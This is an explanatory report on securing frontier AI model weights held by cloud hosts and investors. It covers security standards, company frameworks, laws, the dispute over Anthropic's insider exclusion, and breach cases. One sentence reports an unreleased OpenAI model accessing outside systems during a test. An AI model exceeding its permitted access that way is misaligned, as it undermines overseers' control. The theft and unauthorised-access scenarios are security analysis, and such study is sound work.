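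Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, raises a similar problem. At SL3, labs should look for customers who seem to be doing this and block them, but an investor with permission to distill would pass the check.

The scale also leaves out algorithmic secrets, partly because RAND judged weights easier to protect. An investor's engineer could therefore learn a lab's best training methods without affecting the lab's security level.

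The scale also mostly leaves out early use of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. Strong protection for the weights might not have prevented this.

### Work on the highest level

In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

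The lab would work on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would use encrypted physical media. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the protected zones unescorted, and only in groups of two or more. Vendors without that clearance would need a constant escort, as would some of Amazon's own technicians in a data centre that Amazon owned.

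Thiergart and colleagues also want suppliers to pass the lab's security requirements on to their subcontractors. Their draft covers research and software that would help an attacker build a comparable model, so it protects some of the algorithmic secrets that RAND left out.

The draft suits models that a lab keeps for itself. Customers on the internet could not reach a model on an isolated network, so a lab could not sell access to one through Bedrock as it works today. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a lab close to automating its own research would gain more from using its best model than from selling access to it.

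The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough and whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a capable state. If such links are unsafe, training one model across several sites may be impractical. The draft also lets a lab's security chief approve the lab's own facilities, which gives a partner or regulator little independent assurance.

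Other specialists doubt that labs can do this alone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the most important work in AI security. It placed a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by states first, confidential computing fourth, security audits seventh and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and security testing and could profit from the recommendations. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked for bias. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also led RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

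If the highest security level requires government help, the large cloud companies have a head start. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate clouds for classified US government data, with cleared staff and guarded buildings. A young lab would have to build all of this or rent it from them.

Estimates of labs' current security levels are informal. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force thought most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading labs at roughly SL3. The differences between these estimates may reflect real improvement or just different people guessing. A single level for each lab also doesn't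 show whether security differs between the lab's own machines and those of the companies that host its models.

### What the companies promise

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve AI developers that have published such policies. A company can usually change its own policy, so these policies are weaker commitments than a contract with a partner.

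OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This could matter a great deal for an unreleased model on a partner's machines. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI does not specify which attackers it plans to withstand, so it is hard to tell what security Microsoft or Amazon would have to match.

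In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, with a section on security. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

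Google refers directly to RAND's scale. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raises the bar for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level adds to RAND's SL2 protection against insiders and well-resourced non-government groups. It sounds close to SL3 but does not promise everything in it. The same analysis criticises Google for still relying on its internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. Google applies some protections before a model reaches its danger thresholds, according to Google DeepMind (2025), so a model should have some security while still in training.

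Under its Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, Microsoft aims to stop insiders and most criminal groups from stealing high-risk models. It promises its strongest protection for critical-risk models, and expects this to include physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. It also acknowledges that security practices for critical-risk models need more work.

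All three companies set their security by what a model can do, so the same standard should logically apply to every copy. But a framework commits only the company that adopts it, so OpenAI's does not bind Microsoft when Microsoft runs a GPT model. Microsoft's own framework may cover that copy if Microsoft treats licensed models like its own, and Google's could cover Claude in the same way. Two frameworks might protect the weights better than one, but the companies use different labels and thresholds, so it would be hard to tell which framework was stricter.

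### Who owes the legal duty

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model that poses "systemic risk" to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

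Under the Code's security chapter, companies choose which attackers they aim to stop, but must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. A late draft made SL3 the minimum, but the final version dropped that requirement. Companies must account for all copies of the weights across all devices and locations, so OpenAI could hardly comply without counting Microsoft's copies. Companies must also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights. These duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

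If Amazon holds Claude's weights, Anthropic therefore still has the duty and needs a contract with Amazon to fulfil it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code's chapter, is likewise written from the developer's point of view. Amazon could become a provider itself if it modified Claude heavily. The Commission's guideline threshold is more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Amazon also has security duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, which covers cloud and data-centre companies but has no special rules for weights.

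It is less clear how the Act applies to models used only internally. It mainly covers models on the EU market, and its preamble exempts some that a company uses only for its own work. Under the same passage, however, models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a lab should protect a future product before launch. A model used only inside an American lab might still fall outside the rules.

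California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A licensed transfer to Microsoft is authorised, so the law lets OpenAI decide what security to require in return. Holding a copy does not make Microsoft the developer of OpenAI's model, but Microsoft would have the same duties for any model of its own that met the thresholds.

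SB 53 covers models used only internally. Large developers must address the risks of using them and regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. But they have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might never learn that someone copied a model from a partner's data centre. Still, developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so a lab that promised to protect the copies its partners hold could face a penalty for breaking that promise.

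New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, including on internal use, and like that law, it puts the duty on developers. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly transferred the developer's responsibilities to another company only if that company received full intellectual property rights and the original developer kept none, a test that Microsoft's licence would not have met.

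US federal guidance fits a partner's position better, although it is advisory. In April 2024, the National Security Agency and other agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. They recommend keeping weights in an isolated, protected store, hardening the software that can access them and disabling unnecessary hardware connections. A lab could write these measures into a hosting contract.

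RAND's SL4 includes the controls in FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general security programme for unclassified cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have FedRAMP High approval for parts of their clouds. That approval does not settle whether their own staff should have access to the weights, but it involves outside assessors, which few of the AI-specific standards require.

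| Standard | Treatment of partners | Binding force | Outside verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's levels | Bars third-party services from the weights from SL3; vets investors at SL4 | None, unless a contract or policy adopts them | Outside security tests from SL2 |
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Escorts for vendors; requirements pass to subcontractors | None | The lab's own security chief approves facilities |
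| OpenAI's frameworks | Safeguards depend on the model's capability | Company policy, partly enforceable in California | Mainly internal oversight |
| Google's framework | Security depends on the model's capability | Company policy, partly enforceable in California | Limited |
| Microsoft's framework | Security depends on the model's risk; may cover licensed models | Company policy | Mainly internal oversight |
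| EU AI Act and Code | Provider keeps the duty and must account for all copies | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | Commission can investigate; Code includes outside reviews |
| California's SB 53 | Developer keeps the duty; authorised transfers are allowed | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No compulsory security audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer keeps the duty | Binding from January 2027 | State oversight office |
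| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Addresses organisations that run another developer's AI | Advisory | None |

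## Whether an investor's staff are insiders: the dispute over Anthropic's security commitment

In 2025 Anthropic made a more specific promise than OpenAI's, listing the kinds of attackers its security had to withstand. That November, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking this promise, because its cloud hosts could steal Claude's weights if their executives wanted to. Two Anthropic employees replied. The promise excluded some insiders, and they and Habryka disagreed about whether someone at Amazon or Google can count as an "insider".

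The dispute mixes up three questions: what Anthropic promised, whether a cloud company hosting the weights could steal them, and whether it would try. Habryka could be right about the promise even if no cloud company would ever attempt the theft.

### What Anthropic promised

The promise was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that might, among other dangers, help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale of Anthropic's own that is separate from RAND's.)

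Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees" and untargeted government hacking. Anthropic excluded government programmes aimed specifically at it, as well as about ten other groups that had a state's resources and could build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knew about.

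In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic divided insider risk into two categories:

- "Basic insider risk" comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights. Anthropic promised robust controls against it.
- "Sophisticated insider risk" comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. Anthropic put this out of scope.

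The labels depend on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker in Anthropic's marketing department would be a basic insider, while a novice who could request an hour on a server that handles the weights would be a sophisticated one. In October 2024, Anthropic had announced plans to replace standing access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve. That is a sensible control, but an engineer who can request such access is still a sophisticated insider, the category that the commitment excludes.

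The exclusion was new. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people whom a government had recruited or coerced. Anthropic changed the wording eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, so it never released a model under the stricter wording.

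Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It argued that the weapons danger depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards) is more likely to cause than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. But a single thief could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. The exclusion also weakens the rest of the promise, because a criminal who takes over an engineer's account gets the engineer's access.

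### Habryka's argument

Habryka reasons as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at its cloud hosts.
2. Claude's weights run in ordinary data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Staff could alter the access logs, for example, or divert a new copy of the model to a different machine.
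4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not keeping its promise.

Habryka inferred the weights' locations from the many cloud regions where customers can use Claude. He was right about Amazon and Google, which run Claude on their own machines. His evidence about Microsoft was weaker because he relied on that day's announcement that Microsoft would sell Claude through Foundry, and a marketplace can sell a model that runs elsewhere. This only slightly weakens his argument, which holds if even one of these companies hosts the weights.

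He also slightly overstated the promise. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attackers, not all espionage teams, so a lab that could stop the spies of every company except three might claim to have kept its word. In an exchange on social media, Habryka answered that it would be strange to leave out three of the world's largest companies when they have more reason than most to want Claude's weights. That seems fair, since a car maker, for example, would have little use for them.

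Habryka had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and he didn't think its choice of hosts was especially reckless. He mainly wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company at all.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant even a host's senior executives could not get the weights out. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

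Clinton's two answers are compatible only if the standard Anthropic applies everywhere does not cover theft ordered by a host's executives, so the first answer is less reassuring than it sounds.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said more directly that the threat was out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access. He argued that such people are hard to defend against regardless of who employs them, and that a lab already has selfish reasons to vet them and keep their number small.

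Karnofsky pointed to the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff. An AWS engineer whose job includes maintaining Claude's servers fits this definition quite well. Habryka was worried about Amazon executives, who fit it much less well if they have no permission to access Claude's weights.

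RAND uses "insider" more narrowly. Another commenter searched its report on weight security and found that one aim of SL3 is to reduce insider threats, "e.g., company employees". The "e.g." means that other people could count as insiders, but the commenter found that RAND mentions only employees almost everywhere else it discusses them. RAND also sets separate requirements for suppliers and outside data centres, which would hardly be necessary if it considered their staff ordinary insiders.

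Both usages are reasonable, so Anthropic's own wording is a better guide, and it favours Habryka. Anthropic defined the two kinds of insider in a footnote to the phrase "internal employees". When it explained the May change, it referred to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. In a separate clause, it committed to documenting how its models would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards. A reader in May 2025 would have had little reason to think that the excluded insiders included Amazon's staff.

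Under Anthropic's rules, its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer (the person in charge of carrying out the policy) would decide what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous, and Anthropic would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Its leaders could therefore have adopted Karnofsky's reading internally, but outsiders could not have known.

The choice of reading could greatly change how many people count as insiders. Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. These are personal estimates, and Anthropic has not published a count. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition.

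Habryka counted everyone who could access the machines, because the footnote refers to "access to systems that process model weights", while Karnofsky had in mind people with permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky said he had asked around and still did not know why Anthropic had worded the footnote as it did.

| Possible thief | If only Anthropic's own staff are insiders | If insiders include partners' staff with authorised access to weights |
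| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic engineer with access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Host's engineer with authorised access to the weights | In scope as part of a corporate espionage team | Out of scope |
| Host's technician with physical access only | In scope as part of a corporate espionage team | In scope |
| Host's employee working for a foreign government that targets Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope |

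Late in the exchange, Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against the groups in scope. He counted among these groups partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The espionage team Habryka described could consist entirely of such employees. If they are in scope, Anthropic cannot answer him by relying on the insider exclusion, and has to show that the team would probably fail.

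Anthropic may have had a better defence in its exclusion of about ten very capable groups. Habryka rejected this defence, partly because a host would not need any new software attacks to steal the weights. But Anthropic defined these groups by their capabilities, not by the method they use in a particular theft, and Google employs researchers who find unknown software flaws. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was that its model would not much increase these groups' ability to do harm, which is plausible for Google too. Habryka's stronger objection is that if Amazon and Google qualify, so do many other organisations, and the list would be much longer than ten.

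Neither reading of the commitment would cover the worrying case of a foreign intelligence service that specifically targeted Anthropic by recruiting a technician at one of its hosts.

### Whether a host could take the weights

Neither side offered a test of the theft Habryka described. He relied partly on Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs about confidential computing. He wrote that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and he took the paper's timing as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not fully follow them. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic could have published the recommendations even if its hosts already followed them.

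Another commenter cited AWS's locked-down servers and the outside review of their security. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team could read the weights from a typical rack of servers running Claude.

Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out. He was not confident of this, and he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security. Habryka was not very confident either.

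Both have a point, since a host's protections work much better against a lone technician than against its own management. Determined managers at Amazon or Google could probably get the weights eventually. Habryka's claim that doing so would not be very difficult is harder to accept without a demonstration, especially for a team that must also hide the theft from its own colleagues.

By July 2026, Anthropic required vendors that host its data or infrastructure to maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These terms should help against a careless host or a dishonest technician, but less against an executive who ordered staff to bypass the controls, because auditors mostly see a company's normal operations.

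### Whether a host would try

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of such work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The 6% includes attempts on any competitor's weights, not just Claude's, and attempts that fail. That year ended in November 2026, but his guess is hard to check because a successful theft might never be discovered.

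Karnofsky doubted that the companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners, and he thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued on social media that such a theft would be a serious crime that could send executives to prison, and that it would damage Microsoft far more than it could benefit the company.

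In reply, Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights would raise Microsoft's chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10%. The expected gain would then be 3% of the company's value (10% of 30%). At a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay on average unless exposure cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. He compared the likely scandal to the one at Volkswagen, a large, established company that cheated on emissions tests despite the enormous cost of being discovered.

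The sum leaves out the incentives of the executives, who would risk prison for ordering the theft while shareholders received most of the gain. Cloud companies also have lawful ways to get much of what they might want, such as buying a licence, hiring a lab's researchers or studying its models as a customer. Google has strong models of its own, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's. For these reasons, 6% looks high for a theft ordered by executives, though no one has good data on it.

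A low probability of attack would be a good reason for Anthropic to spend its security budget elsewhere, but it would not show that Anthropic had kept its promise. The promise covered corporate espionage teams as a group, not just those likely to attack.

### The policy now in force

Habryka suggested three fixes to the policy, in order of preference: Anthropic could openly exclude the major computing providers, use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point.

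Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current. That version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the basic and sophisticated categories or the list of attackers in scope. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but says the specifics may change. It has therefore withdrawn the wording that Habryka relied on, but has not settled whether a host's staff are insiders.

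The new version hints at who counts as an insider. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that "malicious employees and other insiders" should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, even if they have the highest level of access. "Other insiders" suggests that the term covers more than employees. Anthropic also mentions contractors and a company's own chief executive, but not a cloud host's staff.

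At the same threshold, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by one would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. The industry has no such regime yet, so Anthropic's reasoning implies that a lab with models this capable should treat Google, Amazon and Microsoft as possible thieves, even if they are also its investors. But Anthropic makes these recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

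In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of weights and serves as its framework under California's SB 53. The RSP remains voluntary, so the new framework is now the main place to look for a binding promise.

Under the new RSP, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the security of model weights. If Anthropic describes a protection in one of these reports, its practice has to match the description, or it has to report any noteworthy change. It could therefore make a commitment about partners' staff in a future report without rewriting the policy again.

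## Whether more custodians mean more ways in

A cloud company that would never steal a lab's model weights may still fail to stop someone else from stealing them. A thief needs only one copy, since all copies are identical. If Anthropic, Amazon and Google each hold a usable copy of the same Claude model, a serious breach at any one of them could expose it, however well the other two guard theirs. Each additional custodian therefore raises the chance of losing the weights, if nothing else changes.

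However, a lab usually takes on a host to avoid running the data centres itself, and it might have run them badly.

### The arithmetic

Write p₁ for the chance that the first custodian loses the weights in a given year, p₂ for the second, and so on. Suppose the failures are independent, meaning that a breach at one company makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every custodian keeps the weights safe is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and the chance that at least one loses them is:

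1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Yearly chance of losing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab at 2%, no other custodian | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Lab at 2%, one cloud at 0.5% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.995 | 2.5% |
| Lab at 2%, three clouds at 0.5% each | 1 − 0.98 × 0.995³ | 3.5% |
| Lab at 2%, three clouds at 1.5% each | 1 − 0.98 × 0.985³ | 6.3% |
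| Lab hosts everything itself, at 5% | 0.05 | 5.0% |

Three clouds with a 0.5% risk each would raise the lab's total risk from 2% to about 3.5%, even though each is four times as safe as the lab. But a lab with a popular model can't realistically keep its risk at 2%, because it needs somewhere to run the model. If it built its own data centres, it would have to guard the buildings, vet the technicians and maintain thousands more machines. If that raised its risk to 5%, it would be worse off than with the three clouds.

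The answer depends heavily on the assumed risks. If the annual risk is 2% for the lab and 5% for self-hosting, three clouds are safer only if each has a risk below about 1% a year. Nobody can measure such risks precisely enough to distinguish 0.5% from 1.5%.

Whether an investor adds exposure also depends on what would replace it. If Amazon had not invested in Anthropic, Anthropic might still have rented Amazon's machines, or it might have gone to a smaller supplier. In November 2025, it announced a $50 billion data-centre programme with Fluidstack, a far younger cloud company than AWS. The number of custodians would be the same in either case, but the weights might be easier to steal from a smaller supplier.

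### When the failures are not independent

Companies that share software or staff can fail together. Suppose the risks for the lab and all three clouds each include the same 0.3% chance of a flaw in a shared component, such as the firmware of an AI chip. The combined risk is then about 2.6% rather than 3.5%, because the shared flaw should be counted once, not four times.

That apparent benefit holds only if each company's own risk stays the same. If the shared component adds 0.3% on top of the original figures, the total rises to about 3.8%. A shared flaw also makes recovery harder, since the lab can't escape it by moving its models to another host with the same component.

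A cloud host's staff pose a greater risk when several labs use the same host. If an AWS engineer can access both Claude and OpenAI's models, each lab would count that engineer as one risk, but a thief who bribed the engineer could steal both labs' models.

Attackers also choose their targets. A well-informed thief with time for one attempt would probably target the weakest custodian, so adding three stronger ones would add little risk. An intelligence service can try all four, which is closer to the case the formula describes.

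The formula applies only where one failure is enough to expose the weights. If a host stores an encrypted copy and the lab keeps the key, a thief needs both. If, to use made-up numbers, the thief has a 5% chance of stealing the file and an independent 2% chance of stealing the key, the risk is 0.1%. Keeping the key separate helps protect stored backups but does much less for a running model.

### The stolen Microsoft key

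In May 2023, hackers began reading the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The main account of the attack, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), attributes it to Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese state. The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

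When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. Storm-0558 could therefore access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

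The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it had written its own alert and paid Microsoft extra for the logs the alert used. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months later it still did not know. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.

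A customer with excellent security of its own could have lost its email through Microsoft's mistakes. An email pass can't decrypt a model, and nothing in the Board's account suggests that Storm-0558 was after AI weights. But if a host checked similar passes to decide who could use a lab's decryption key, a forged one could be enough to get the weights. A forged pass would be less likely to work if the key service also required an attestation.

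Storm-0558 had also entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software firm that Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believes the group compromised an engineer's laptop there before the acquisition. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate account without detecting the compromise. Microsoft suspects a link between this intrusion and the key theft but has no specific evidence of one. A lab that chooses Microsoft as a host also takes on the risks of companies that Microsoft buys later.

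Google's security researchers linked at least one entity connected to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that stole intellectual property from Google. If the researchers are right, the same attackers have spent well over a decade studying how large technology companies manage logins, and what they learn at one company may help them attack the next. This is another reason to doubt that the clouds' risks are independent.

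### Other lapses at Microsoft and Amazon

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into its corporate email. The hackers guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not investigate this attack, but notes that the hackers reached highly sensitive email accounts, source code repositories and internal systems.

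Microsoft said in March 2024 that it had found no evidence of a breach in the systems it hosts for customers. But it acknowledged that some of the stolen emails contained secrets customers had shared with it. A lab's plans and methods could leak the same way if its engineers discuss them with an investor by email, even if the thieves never break into the data centre.

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using China-based teams for this work. ProPublica identified a risk but did not find a theft. The risk existed even though Microsoft's government cloud had FedRAMP High approval, so a lab should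 be wary of treating that approval as proof that a host's staffing is sound.

Amazon's best-known case is the 2019 theft of data on more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One, which stored it on AWS. The thief, Paige Thompson, was a former AWS engineer who had left about three years earlier. Thompson got in through a badly configured firewall in the bank's own set-up, not through Amazon's internal systems. In the formula's terms, this was mostly the customer's risk. A lab can make the same sort of mistake even when its cloud provider's systems work as intended.

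In 2020, US prosecutors charged six people with paying more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors to help certain sellers on its online shop. The staff worked on the shop, not the cloud, and the weights of a leading model should be much harder to reach than a seller's account. But the weights are also worth vastly more, so a thief could afford to offer a technician far larger bribes.

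### Linwei Ding at Google

Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was also starting an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

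Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking app on a work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, according to the 2024 indictment. Fortune (2024) reported that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide Ding's trips to China. Google did not learn until three days after Ding resigned that Ding had presented as chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. By then, the stolen files had been outside Google's control for months.

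A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want to make money off the Chinese government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September, the court sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the theft, according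 to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding took Google's own secrets, not a customer's, and they did not include weights. The case is therefore better evidence about algorithmic secrets, which fit in a note-taking app, than about a terabyte of encrypted weights. It is still worrying, because the theft worked for more than a year at a company with one of the best security teams in the industry. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and a more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for longer. Ding's short sentence also slightly weakens the argument that fear of prison would deter a host's staff from stealing.

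### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later. Its source was one unnamed person, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration to support the account.

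One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's model Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used that member's access and guessed where the model was, using information hackers had stolen earlier from Mercor, a start-up that supplies labs with training data. The group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models, according to a report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

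Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address. A web address lets someone send requests to the model but doesn't give them a copy of its weights. None of these reports describes a theft of weights, so the group gained only the ability to use the model. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking.

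David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because about 40 companies, with perhaps thousands of staff, had access to the model. "The more they add to this elite group," Lindner argued, the more likely a leak became. This is the reasoning behind the formula, applied to users instead of custodians. But the people who got in did so through a contractor that was helping with Anthropic's own work. There is no sign that Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, which all had permission to use the model, played any part.

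Tom's Hardware reports that the hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, widely used software for connecting programs to AI models, and that LiteLLM's own breach allegedly involved false security credentials from another supplier, Delve. Mercor handles data for several AI developers, so a breach there could expose secrets from more than one of them. A lab that turned down Amazon's money and hired a dozen small suppliers instead could easily end up with more supplier connections like these.

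### The case for large hosts

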